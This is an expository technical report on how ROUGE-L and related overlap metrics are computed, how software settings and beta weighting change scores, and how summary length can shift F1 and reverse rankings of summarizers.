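# ROUGE-L, Summary Length and Disagreement Between Text-Overlap Metrics

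## What an overlap metric measures

ROUGE-L scores a machine-written summary by comparing it with a human-written summary of the same text. A program finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both summaries in the same order, then compares its length with the lengths of the two summaries. Researchers call such formulas overlap metrics because they grade a text by the words, or runs of words, it shares with a human-written one.

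Overlap metrics are appealing because they save human work. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), which introduced the ROUGE family of metrics, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the summarization competitions of the time would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. A program computes the overlap in minutes. *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of the summarization papers in recent proceedings of three language-technology conferences. The challenge described in *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) also used ROUGE-L to score the summaries that teams submitted.

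Which of two summarizers scores higher on the same test articles sometimes depends on the scoring formula. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) trained several neural networks to summarize news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. One was a baseline, and another used "hierarchical attention", which weighs whole sentences of the article as well as single words. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks*, Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz (2025) asked open-source language models for two-sentence summaries of stories from the same collection. In the table, ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. Scores run from 0 to 100, and bold marks the higher score of each pair.

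| Study | Summarizer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nallapati and colleagues | Baseline network | 32.49 | 11.84 | **29.47** |
| | Hierarchical attention | **32.75** | **12.21** | 29.01 |
| Aly and colleagues | Llama-2-70b-chat | **38.19** | 14.28 | **24.56** |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.12 | **15.34** | 23.51 |

The first reversal may be noise. The gaps in that pair are under half a point, and Nallapati and colleagues reported statistical significance only for a third network, which beat both networks in the pair on every measure. The gaps in the second pair are between one and two points, on 2,000 articles, and researchers routinely declare a winner on margins of that size.

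### Precision, recall and F1

An overlap metric compares the text under evaluation, called the *candidate*, with a human-written text called the *reference*. The software first splits both into *tokens*, which here are words. A word that occurs twice counts as two tokens.

Suppose the reference is "the council voted to close the old bridge", which has eight words, and the candidate is "the council closed the bridge", which has five. Four of the candidate's words match words in the reference: "the", "council", the second "the" and "bridge". "Closed" doesn't match, because the reference has "close". *Precision* is the share of the candidate's words that match, here 4/5, or 0.80. *Recall* is the share of the reference's words that the candidate matches, here 4/8, or 0.50.

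Each reference word can be matched only once. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) showed why in *BLEU*, using a candidate that consists of the word "the" repeated seven times. If one "the" in the reference could match all seven, precision would be perfect. Their reference contains only two, so matching each one once gives a precision of 2/7.

Precision or recall alone is easy to game by changing the summary's length. Another candidate from the same paper is just "of the". Both words occur in the sixteen-word reference, so precision is 1, but recall is 2/16. A candidate that copies the entire article has high recall but very low precision. The usual solution is to report *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays near the smaller number. For "of the", F1 is 0.22, while an ordinary average would be 0.56. For the council example, F1 is 0.62.

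Some notation makes the role of length visible. Let *m* be the number of words in the reference and *n* the number in the candidate. ROUGE-L takes as its count of matches *L*, the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of words found in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. The four matches in the council example happen to be in order, so *L* is 4 there too. Then:

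- precision = *L*/*n*
- recall = *L*/*m*
- F1 = 2*L*/(*m* + *n*)

Substituting the first two lines into the formula for a harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), gives the last line. The *length ratio*, *n*/*m*, is the candidate's length divided by the reference's, which is 5/8, or 0.625, in the example.

F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight, is the β = 1 case of a more general formula, (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision). As β grows, the result approaches recall. ROUGE-L can therefore mean different things in different papers, depending on the value of β, which authors do not always report.

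### From single scores to a system ranking

To compare summarizers, researchers run each one on every text in a test set, score each summary against its reference, and average each summarizer's scores. Lin used this method, as did Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018) in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*. Sorting the summarizers by average score gives the *system ranking*, and two metrics disagree about systems when they produce different rankings. A summarizer with a lower average may still score higher on half of the texts.

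Software settings change these averages a good deal. In the council example, a program that strips word endings before matching would pair "closed" with "close" and raise F1 from 0.62 to 0.77. In *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, Hong, Conroy and colleagues (2014) found three published figures for the ROUGE-1 recall of one well-known summarizer, CLASSY 04, on the same test data: 39.1%, 38.3% and 30.8%. A ranking compiled from scores in different papers is therefore worth very little.

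The choice of reference also affects how a metric ranks systems. *References Matter* used collections in which several people had summarized each article. It drew one human summary per article at random as the reference, ranked the systems, and repeated this a hundred times. It then compared the rankings from different draws by rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is 1 when two orders are identical. For ROUGE and BLEU, these correlations were generally very weak to moderate. The exception was a set of very short summaries, where the average correlation stayed above 0.7.

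### Wording and meaning

Lin built ROUGE for summaries. Papineni and colleagues built BLEU for machine translation and modeled it on word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition, which counts the substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate a transcript from what the speaker said. BLEU measures the precision of runs of one to four words and penalizes short output.

These tasks have different length requirements. A transcript should contain only the words spoken, and all of them, so a missing word is an error. A translation should carry over everything in the original, which limits how much its length can vary. A summary is meant to leave out most of its source, and two people can reasonably disagree about how much to keep. A length rule suited to transcripts may therefore work poorly for summaries.

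ROUGE, BLEU and word error rate compare wording, not meaning. In one example that Nallapati and colleagues printed as a success, the human headline was "transactions dip at nigerian stock exchange" and the network wrote "transactions at nigerian stock exchange down". Five of the six words match, in order. If the network had written "up" instead of "down", the headline would have been false, but its score would have been the same under all three metrics.

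Overlap metrics can also score good text too low. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) describes a factually correct answer that receives a lower ROUGE score because it uses synonyms. In *References Matter*, human summaries of news stories averaged 28.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L when scored against other people's summaries of the same stories. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a summary is bad, since even competent writers receive one.

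### How length became a problem

For years the field kept length out of the comparison by fixing it in the rules. The Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), yearly evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set target lengths for summaries. Over and Yen's *An Introduction to DUC-2004* lists targets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words for 2001, a similar range for 2002, and 10 and 100 words for 2003. Shapira and colleagues recount that assessors wrote separate references for each length in the first two years. That was expensive, and later rounds had one length per task.

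NIST's *DUC 2004* set the limit at 75 bytes for a very short summary and 665 bytes for a short one, where a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. NIST cut off anything beyond the limit and gave no bonus for stopping early. It had in mind an application with a fixed amount of space to fill, where text that does not fit is useless and a summary that comes up short wastes space. By NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*, the limit was 250 words, with the same truncation and no bonus for brevity.

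Recall was a sensible score under such rules, and Lin notes that DUC set β so high that only recall counted. If every candidate for a given text has the same *n*, and the reference has a fixed *m*, only *L* varies, so precision, recall and F1 rank the candidates in the same order.

A byte limit does not fully control length, though, because a system that uses shorter words can fit more of them in. Hong and colleagues observed that this noticeably affected ROUGE, especially recall, so they cut every summary at 100 words instead. Even then, the metrics did not fully agree. A system called DPP had the best ROUGE-1 recall (39.79, against 38.41 for ICSISumm), while ICSISumm led on ROUGE-2 (9.78 against 9.62). Much of this disagreement is explained by the systems' designs, since DPP's developers had tuned it to maximize ROUGE-1 and ICSISumm picks sentences to cover frequent word pairs. Only the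 ROUGE-1 gap was statistically significant, so the results look more like a win for DPP on ROUGE-1 and a tie on ROUGE-2 than a real contradiction. Still, equal length does not make all metrics interchangeable.

Comparing systems at one fixed length does not establish which is best at other lengths. *DUC in context* (2007) reported little difference in relative performance from one target length to another. But Shapira and colleagues reexamined the 2001 data and found that the human rankings of systems at 50 words and at 400 words had a rank correlation of only 0.61. The system ranked first at 50 words was sixth at 400.

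*How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) dates the end of this rule to 2015, when neural summarizers that determined their own output length arrived. Recall was no longer a safe measure, because a system could raise it just by writing more. Nallapati and colleagues argued for F1 instead in 2016. They wrote that recall at a fixed limit makes results hard to compare, because the limit varies between collections, and that recall without a limit "unfairly favors longer summaries". They used F1, as two earlier papers had done, because it needs no limit and "can penalize longer summaries".

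In their own experiments, the choice of score affected how long the summaries were. On a headline collection scored by F1, their networks chose when to stop and averaged about eight words, close to the human average of 8.7. For the DUC data, where the official score was still recall at 75 bytes, they prevented the networks from ending a summary themselves and made each one exactly 30 words long, because stopping early could only have lowered the score.

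F1 also posed a problem for systems that copy whole sentences from the article. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) describes one that always took its three top-ranked sentences, which gave it high recall but reduced its precision. Its developers suggested that adjusting the length might raise its F1 further, which could happen without the system choosing better sentences.

According to Sun and colleagues, the rest of the neural literature took up F1 "without further discussion". The argument for F1 is that it can penalize longer summaries, but it does not always do so. In 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), each extra word adds one to the denominator whether or not it matches, and adds two to the numerator if it lengthens the common subsequence. Whether longer summaries score lower in practice depends on how many of the extra words match, and Sun and colleagues went on to measure this effect. Some researchers control length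 directly instead of relying on F1 to account for it. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) describes a comparison that uses only articles with human summaries of 95 to 105 words and instructs each language model to write 100. This is close to the old DUC arrangement, except that a model can exceed the requested length and nobody cuts off the excess.

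## How ROUGE-L is computed

A program computes *m* and *n* in 2*L*/(*m* + *n*) by counting the words in each text. Finding *L*, the length of the longest common subsequence, requires a search because two texts usually have many common subsequences.

Lin defines a subsequence of a text as a sequence of its words at strictly increasing positions, so words can be skipped but not reordered. "Police the gunman" is a subsequence of "police killed the gunman", with its words at positions 1, 3 and 4. "The police" is not, because "the" comes after "police" in the text. ROUGE-2 and BLEU do not allow skipped words within a match.

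### Finding the longest common subsequence

A text of 50 different words has about a quadrillion subsequences, so a program can't check them one by one. It uses dynamic programming instead, which means solving the problem for short beginnings of the two texts, storing the answers in a table, and building the longer answers from the shorter ones. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the reference up to that row's word and the candidate up to that column's word. The first row and column stand for an empty text and contain zeros. Two rules fill in the rest:

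- If the row's word and the column's word are the same, take the number diagonally up and to the left, and add 1.
- If they differ, copy the larger of the number above and the number to the left.

When the two words match, the first rule adds the shared word to the longest common chain that ends before it in both texts. The second rule applies when the words differ. They can't both end a common chain, so at least one can be dropped. The program tries dropping each and keeps the longer result.

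Lin's example has "police killed the gunman" as the reference and "police kill the gunman" as the candidate. With the reference down the side and the candidate across the top, the table is:

| | (empty) | police | kill | the | gunman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| police | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| killed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| gunman | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

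"Police" matches in the first column, so the rest of its row is also 1. "Killed" matches nothing, so its row repeats the one above. "The" and "gunman" add one each. The bottom right cell covers both complete texts, so its value, 3, is *L*. Both texts have four words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 3/4, or 0.75.

Now take the candidate "the gunman kill police", which reverses who did what to whom:

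| | (empty) | the | gunman | kill | police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| police | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| killed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| gunman | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The same three words match as before, but "police" now comes after "the gunman", so it can't be part of the same common subsequence. *L* is 2 and the score is 2/4, or 0.50. ROUGE-2 gives both candidates the same score, since each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. Lin took this as evidence that ROUGE-L works reliably on single sentences, but one four-word example is weak evidence for that. "Police freed the gunman" would also score 0.75, despite its different meaning.

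ROUGE-L counts only the words in one longest chain of in-order matches and ignores any other matches. In "the gunman police killed", all four words match the reference, "police killed the gunman", and so do the pairs "the gunman" and "police killed". But the pairs are in the wrong order, so a chain can include only one of them, and *L* is again 2. ROUGE-L therefore gives this candidate the same score as "the gunman kill police" and a lower score than "police kill the gunman". ROUGE-2 ranks it first because it matches two of the three reference pairs, while the others match one each. All three candidates have four words, so metrics can disagree even when candidates are the same length.

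Every word in the common subsequence is also a word the two sentences share, so ROUGE-L never exceeds ROUGE-1 on a single pair of sentences if both scores use the same weighting. It is lower when the shared words appear in a different order in each sentence.

The search takes little compute. Lin and Och note in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* that its running time grows with *m* × *n*, the number of cells. Comparing two 60-word summaries takes 3,600 cells.

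### Weighting precision and recall

Putting *L*/*n* for precision and *L*/*m* for recall into the general F formula gives:

F = (1 + β²) × (*L*/*n*) × (*L*/*m*) / (*L*/*m* + β² × *L*/*n*)

Multiplying the top and bottom by *mn*/*L* simplifies this to:

F = (1 + β²)*L* / (*n* + β²*m*)

With β = 1, the formula becomes 2*L*/(*m* + *n*). Dividing the top and bottom of the general formula by β² gives ((1/β² + 1)*L*)/(*n*/β² + *m*), which approaches *L*/*m*, or recall, as β grows. DUC used a very large β, so the score there did not depend on *n*. With β = 0, the formula gives *L*/*n*, or precision.

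In other words, ROUGE-L divides *L* by a weighted average of the two lengths, in which the reference's length has β² times the weight of the candidate's. Some software expresses the same choice with a number α between 0 and 1, where α = 1/(1 + β²):

F = *L* / (α*n* + (1 − α)*m*)

Setting α = 0.5 gives F1, α = 0 gives recall and α = 1 gives precision. *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005) explains that the original script printed only recall before version 1.5 because DUC's rules limited summary length. Version 1.5 added precision and an F score, with α = 0.5 as the default, for evaluations that don't enforce a summary length.

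### Summaries of several sentences

So far each text has been a single sentence. For longer texts, ROUGE-L has two versions, which can give very different scores.

*Whole-text ROUGE-L* ignores sentence boundaries and finds one longest common subsequence between the full reference and the full candidate. *Summary-level ROUGE-L* takes each reference sentence in turn, finds its longest common subsequence with every candidate sentence, and marks the reference words in those subsequences. Each marked word counts once, even if several candidate sentences match it. The total count over all reference sentences replaces *L*, while *m* and *n* are still the total lengths.

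Lin's example has one reference sentence, w1 w2 w3 w4 w5, and two candidate sentences, w1 w2 w6 w7 w8 and w1 w3 w8 w9 w5. The first shares w1 w2 with the reference and the second shares w1 w3 w5. Together they cover w1, w2, w3 and w5, four of the five reference words, so recall is 4/5. The two candidate sentences have ten words in all, so precision is 4/10 and F1 is 0.53.

Whole-text ROUGE-L gives the same result here because w1 w2 w3 w5 appears in order across the two candidate sentences. Swapping those sentences shortens the longest common subsequence to w1 w3 w5, so *L* falls to 3, but the summary-level count stays at 4.

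The gap can be much larger with longer texts. Suppose a reference has three ten-word sentences that share no words, and the candidate consists of the same sentences in reverse order. A chain can't use words from two sentences, because any two sentences appear in the opposite order in the candidate. The longest chain is one complete sentence, so *L* is 10 and the whole-text score is 10/30, or 0.33. The summary-level calculation matches each reference sentence to its exact copy, so the score is 1.

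Which score is fairer depends on the text. Three independent facts about a company are equally useful in any order, so 0.33 is a harsh score for shuffling them. A story told backward should score lower, but summary-level ROUGE-L can't penalize the order of its sentences.

The summary-level definition also leaves a few things for programmers to settle. Lin's formula as printed can produce a precision above 1. For example, if two reference sentences both contain "the" and the candidate consists of a single "the", the count is 2 and *n* is 1. A program therefore has to limit the matches for each word to the number of times the candidate contains it. The definition also doesn't determine which match to use when a sentence has two equally long ones. If the reference is again "police killed the gunman" and the candidate has two sentences, "the gunman police killed" and "police killed", the first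 sentence could match on either "the gunman" or "police killed". Recall is 1 if the program picks "the gunman", because the two sentences together then cover all four reference words, and 0.5 if it picks "police killed", because they cover only two.

Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, which several other packages copy or build on, computes both versions. The whole-text version is called rougeL, and the documentation describes it as "sentence-level". The summary-level version is called rougeLsum, and it treats each line break as the end of a sentence. If neither text contains line breaks, the program treats each text as one sentence and rougeLsum equals rougeL, unless the user switches on automatic sentence splitting. In the reversed example, missing line breaks alone would lower rougeLsum from a perfect score to 0.33.

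### Several references

When a candidate has several references, Lin (2004) compares it with each one and keeps the highest score. Lin's script also uses jackknifing. With four references, it leaves out each one in turn, takes the highest score against the remaining three, and averages the four results. This makes human and machine scores comparable, because a human summary that is one of the four references can be scored only against the other three.

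By 2005 the ROUGE script could either average the scores against each reference or take the highest one. Lin recommended averaging for summaries, because several different summaries can be equally good, and taking the highest score for translations, because matching one acceptable version is enough.

Lin and Och's translation paper has a third rule, which takes the highest precision and the highest recall separately, even if they come from different references. The resulting score can be higher than the candidate would get against any single reference. Suppose a candidate has six words. One reference consists of the first four of them, so recall is 1, precision is 4/6 and F1 is 0.80. Another has twelve words, including all six in order, so precision is 1, recall is 6/12 and F1 is 0.67. Under the third rule, precision and recall are both 1, so the final score is 1, although the candidate matches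 neither reference exactly.

### ROUGE-W

ROUGE-L doesn't penalize gaps between matching words, so it doesn't distinguish a copied phrase from the same words scattered in the same order through a sentence. Lin illustrates this with the reference A B C D E F G and the candidates A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D. Both candidates have an *L* of 4 out of seven words, so both score 0.571.

ROUGE-W is a variant that favors unbroken matches. It gives a run of *k* matched words a weight of, for example, *k*² instead of *k*, then takes a square root to return to the original scale. The first candidate has one run of four, which earns 16. The second has four runs of one, which earn 4 in total. Dividing by 7² and taking the square root gives 0.571 and 0.286. The usual weight is *k* to the power 1.2, which penalizes broken matches much less, so the second candidate would get 0.45. The use of 1.2 later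 led to problems in ROUGE-L itself.

### How much the settings matter

Most papers don't report enough for a reader to tell which of these calculations produced a score. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores and found that only 5% listed their settings and 35% cited a software package. Of the package citations, 76% were to software with scoring errors. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used such software, assuming authors who cited no package chose faulty ones at the same rate.

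To find the errors, Grusky ran 17 packages on summaries of about 13,000 news articles and compared every score with the output of Lin's original script. Only one package matched throughout. The test is strict, and for ROUGE-L it counts a difference in definition as an error. Google's whole-text score differed from the original on 97% of the summaries. Its summary-level score matched on all of them with stemming (stripping word endings before matching) off, but differed on 19% with stemming on. The 76% figure is therefore best read as the share of citations to packages that can give a nonstandard score, since some of those papers will have used settings that work correctly.

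The differences are large compared with the margins that researchers care about. Grusky used various settings to score Lead-3, a simple summarizer that copies the first three sentences of each article, on articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection. The starting point was the original script's F1 without stemming.

| Change in settings | Change in ROUGE-L, in points |
|---|---|
| Ignore sentence boundaries | −11.17 |
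| End a sentence at every period | −3.44 |
| Remove common words such as "the" | −0.99 |
| Use β = 1.2 instead of 1 | +1.21 |
| Apply stemming | +1.31 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +9.92 |

For comparison, the average difference in ROUGE-L between the five best models on this collection was 0.53 points.

The first row may explain why the gap between ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L differs so much between two studies cited at the start of this report. ROUGE-L was three or four points below ROUGE-1 for the networks that Nallapati and colleagues trained, but about 13 points below for the language models that Aly and colleagues tested on the same collection. Ignoring sentence boundaries lowers ROUGE-L by about that much and doesn't affect ROUGE-1, so the second study probably used whole-text ROUGE-L and the first the summary-level version. If so, comparing 29.47 from one with 24.56 from the other is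 almost useless for judging the summarizers.

Stemming may have affected a published ranking. The neural summarizers BART and PEGASUS have reported ROUGE-L scores of 40.90 and 41.11 on this collection, but according to Grusky, only the PEGASUS score used stemming. If stemming helped BART even a quarter as much as it helped Lead-3, BART would be ahead. Repeating the BART evaluation with a newer version of the same package won't reproduce the old score, because the package now stems by default.

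Grusky traced the β = 1.2 setting to a mistake in a Microsoft package popular for scoring image captions. Its programmers had confused two options of the original script and used the ROUGE-W weight, 1.2, as β. Grusky writes that the error inflates scores in hundreds of papers, but it raises a score only when the candidate is longer than the reference. This is because a higher β moves the score toward recall, which exceeds precision only for longer candidates. Lead-3's score rose because its extracts tend to be long. Candidates shorter than the reference score lower, as in the council example from the previous section, with *L* = 4, *m* = 8 and *n* = 5, where changing β from 1 to 1.2 lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.59.

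As a demonstration, Grusky raised Lead-3's ROUGE-L from 36.58 to 73.89 without changing the summaries, by choosing a faulty package and a favorable configuration. The best real model in the comparison scored 44.57.

### Defaults in current packages

Packages differ in what they compute by default. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for ROUGE* describes a wrapper around Google's code with stemming off. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* imitates the same code, also with stemming off, and keeps the best score when there are several references. Google Cloud's *Class Rouge (1.153.1)* has both stemming and automatic sentence splitting off. However, the usage examples in Google's documentation turn stemming on, so two people who copy different examples can get different results from essentially the same program.

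β varies more. TensorFlow follows the original script's α = 0.5. aac-metrics' *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.rouge_l*, a package for scoring descriptions of audio, retains the 1.2 from the captioning software, along with the rule that takes the highest precision and highest recall separately. PaddleNLP also defaults to 1.2. Abydos, a library of text-similarity measures, uses β = 8, which is recall in all but name. PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.nlp.rouge* sets α to 0, so the number it labels "Rouge-L-F" is recall unless the user changes the setting. In its own worked example, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5 and the "F" score is 0.5, where F1 would be 0.55.

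*Evaluate Summarization*, a Google Cloud tutorial by Leite and Soares, recalculates β for every candidate as precision divided by recall, a ratio that appears in a technical remark in Lin's paper. This ratio equals *m*/*n*, so β depends on the candidate's length. The score is closer to recall for short candidates and closer to precision for long ones, so the lower of the two always gets more weight.

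Applied to the council example without stemming, these defaults give four different scores:

| Software | β | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Lin's script; Google | 1 | 0.62 |
| aac-metrics | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| Leite and Soares | precision/recall, here 1.6 | 0.56 |
| PyTorch | infinite (recall only) | 0.50 |

Capital letters can matter too. promptfoo's *js-rouge*, a JavaScript version, treats "The" and "the" as different words by default, while Hugging Face's ignores capitalization.

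Checking that an unfamiliar package gives 0.75 on Lin's gunman example won't detect a wrong β. Both sentences have four words, so precision equals recall and every weighting gives the same score. The js-rouge documentation also lists 0.75, and Leite and Soares get it from both their own function and Google's package, even though the two weight precision and recall differently. Detecting a wrong β requires a candidate and a reference of different lengths.

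## How candidate length changes a ROUGE-L score

Even with the same software and settings, ROUGE-L can rank a long summary above or below a short one for reasons that have little to do with quality. F1 is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), so the effect of extra words depends on how much *L* grows along with *n*. The exact condition for a gain follows from this formula, and it applies to whole-text ROUGE-L and, with the number of shared words in place of *L*, to ROUGE-1.

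### Recall and the upper limit on F1

Adding words to a candidate never lowers *L*. A subsequence can skip words, so any subsequence the reference shared with the original candidate is also in the longer one. The reference's length *m* doesn't change, so recall, *L*/*m*, either stays the same or rises. Each new word adds at most one to *L*.

The gain depends on where the new word goes. In the council example, the reference ends with "the old bridge" and the candidate is "the council closed the bridge". Inserting "old" before "bridge" raises *L* from 4 to 5 and F1 from 0.62 to 0.71. Adding "old" at the end leaves *L* at 4, because "old" comes before "bridge" in the reference, and F1 falls to 0.57.

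A long enough candidate can reach perfect recall without summarizing anything. Suppose a reference has 50 different words, and a candidate lists all of them alphabetically, 50 times over. The longest common subsequence can take one word from each repetition, in the reference's order, so its length *L* is 50 and recall is 1. But the candidate has 2,500 words, so precision is 0.02 and F1 is about 0.04.

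*L* also can't exceed the length of the shorter text, because every word in the chain has to occur in both. This puts an upper limit on F1:

F1 ≤ 2 × min(*m*, *n*) / (*m* + *n*)

With a 50-word reference, a 25-word candidate can score at most 50/75, or 0.67, and a 100-word candidate can score at most 100/150, which is also 0.67. At a quarter or four times the reference's length, the limit is 0.40. The limit is always the same for a length ratio and its inverse. Equal differences in word count give different limits, so a candidate 25 words too long can score up to 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one 25 words too short.

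This limit has little direct effect on ordinary summaries, because their scores are far below it. A candidate can score 0.30, close to the human average in *References Matter*, at any length from about 18% of the reference's length to 5.7 times that length. The limit matters much more when the reference is only a few words long. A candidate ten times as long as its reference can't score above 0.18, even if it contains the whole reference.

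### When extra words raise F1

Suppose that adding *k* words to a candidate lengthens the common subsequence by *d*. The new score is 2(*L* + *d*)/(*m* + *n* + *k*). This is a weighted average of two numbers: the old F1, with weight *m* + *n*, and 2*d*/*k*, with weight *k*. The average is higher than the old F1 only if 2*d*/*k* is, so the score rises only if:

*d*/*k* > F1/2

In other words, new text raises F1 if the share of its words that extend the match is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.30, the share has to exceed 15%. Take a candidate and a reference of 50 words each, with an *L* of 15. Adding 20 words changes the score as follows:

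| New words that extend the match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the addition) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 of 20 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 of 20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the new text matches less often than the old text did, so precision falls, but F1 still rises. New text raises precision only if its match rate is above the current precision, *L*/*n*. To raise F1, its match rate only has to be above *L*/(*m* + *n*), which is always lower. This threshold is half the current precision when the candidate and reference are equally long, and a third when the candidate is half as long as the reference. Short candidates can therefore gain F1 from text that matches even less often relative to their current precision.

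Nallapati and colleagues wrote that F1 "solves this problem" of recall favoring longer summaries, but by this rule it does so only in part.

The same rule holds for classifiers, programs that decide which items in a collection belong to a category. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier aiming for the highest F1 should include an item only if its probability of belonging is at least half of that F1. The cutoff therefore never exceeds 50%, and it depends on the other items. In one of their examples, an item with a 10% chance of belonging should be included if it is the best one available. If many other items have a 50% chance, the highest F1 is about 2/3 and the cutoff is about 1/3, so the item should be left out.

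Adding the same sentence to two summaries can therefore raise one score and lower the other. Suppose the reference and both candidates are 50 words long, and the added sentence has ten words and adds two to the match. An F1 of 0.30 then rises to 0.31, while an F1 of 0.50 falls to 0.49. A stock closing sentence could thus raise a weak summarizer's score and lower a strong one's.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that when a classifier has no useful information and gives every item the same probability, labeling every item positive gives the highest expected F1. The equivalent for text is a candidate whose match rate stays constant as it gets longer. If 30% of its words extend the match, F1 against a 50-word reference is 0.30 at 50 words and 0.40 at 100. F1 keeps rising until about 167 words, when the match covers the entire reference.

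As a real summary gets longer, the share of its new words that match the reference probably falls, because the remaining reference words become harder to match. F1 keeps rising until that share drops to half the F1 score, and then it falls. This can happen at a length well above or below the reference's.

### A larger β favors length more

With a general β, the score is (1 + β²)*L*/(*n* + β²*m*). The same algebra gives a cutoff of *L*/(*n* + β²*m*), which is the current score divided by 1 + β². *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (Chzhen, 2019) proves the corresponding result for classifiers with any β. It leaves the factor 1 + β² out of the score, so its cutoff equals the score itself.

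The 50-word candidate with an *L* of 15 is useful for comparing settings, because it scores 0.30 under every β. The cutoffs, however, are very different:

| Setting | β | Share of new words that must extend the match |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | more than 30% |
| F1 | 1 | more than 15% |
| Image-captioning software | 1.2 | more than 12.3% |
| Abydos | 8 | more than 0.46% |
| Recall | infinite | any match is enough |

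With β = 8, adding 200 words raises a candidate's score if just one of them extends the match. When β is above 1, the maximum possible score is also higher for a candidate that is too long than for one that is too short by the same factor. With β = 1.2, the maximum is 0.71 for a candidate twice the reference's length and 0.63 for one half its length.

These cutoffs assume a fixed β, so they don't apply to Leite and Soares's function, which recalculates β from each candidate's length.

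### A rank reversal

Suppose two summarizers each write a candidate summary for the same 50-word reference. Candidate A has 40 words and B has 80. The table gives A's scores and two possible results for B.

| Candidate | *n* | *L* | Precision | Recall | F1 | Score with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.400 | 0.392 |
| B, if *L* = 27 | 80 | 27 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.415 | 0.433 |
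| B, if *L* = 25 | 80 | 25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.385 | 0.401 |

A has higher precision and B has higher recall in both cases, but the order by F1 changes. A's F1 is 0.40, so by the F1/2 rule B scores higher only if it has more than eight additional matches, which is 20% of its 40 extra words. At exactly eight (*L* = 26), the two candidates tie at 0.40. The rule applies even if B doesn't contain A's text, because F1 depends only on *L* and the lengths of the candidate and reference.

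With β = 1.2, the mistaken setting in the Microsoft captioning package, B ranks first even when *L* is 25. This reverses the F1 ranking of the two candidates.

This doesn't show which summary is better. When *L* is 27, B has 53 words outside the match, compared with 22 for A. Those words could be accurate details missing from the reference, paraphrases of its content, or errors, and ROUGE-L scores them all the same way. A difference of only two matched words also determines which summary scores higher, and those words could be "the" and "of".

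### Chance matches

Almost any two English texts have a common subsequence because they share common words like "the" and "of". "The mayor of the town resigned" and "the price of the ticket rose" are unrelated, but both contain "the … of the". Each has six words and *L* is 3, so their F1 is 0.50.

*Expected length of the longest common subsequence for large alphabets*, by Kiwi, Loebl and Matoušek, describes a mid-1970s result by Václav Chvátal and David Sankoff on the length of such accidental matches in random sequences. If two sequences are equally long and each symbol is drawn independently from the same set, the expected length of their longest common subsequence approaches a fixed share of the sequence length as the sequences get longer. For two coin-flip sequences, that share is between 79% and 83%, although the sequences are unrelated.

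A larger set of symbols gives fewer accidental matches. Kiwi and colleagues proved that with *V* equally likely symbols, the share approaches 2/√*V* as *V* grows. For a vocabulary of 30,000 equally common words, the share would be about 1%, which is small enough to ignore.

Real words are far from equally common, however. *Systematic assessment of the expected length, variance and distribution* (Ning and Choi, 2013) reports a conjecture that the shared subsequence is shorter than it would be with an effective number of equally common symbols. That number is one divided by the probability that two randomly drawn symbols are the same, which is the sum of the squared symbol frequencies.

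Suppose "the" makes up 6% of a text, four other words make up 3% each, and the rest are too rare to matter. The squared frequencies add up to 0.0072, so the effective vocabulary is about 139 words. The limit for chance matches is then about 17% of the text's length instead of 1%.

In short texts, the share of chance matches is below these limits. Ning and Choi calculated the average length of the longest common subsequence over all possible pairs of short coin-flip sequences, and ran simulations for longer ones. The average was 56% of the sequence length for two flips, 72% for 15 and 82% for 5,000. So the share of chance matches grows as both texts get longer.

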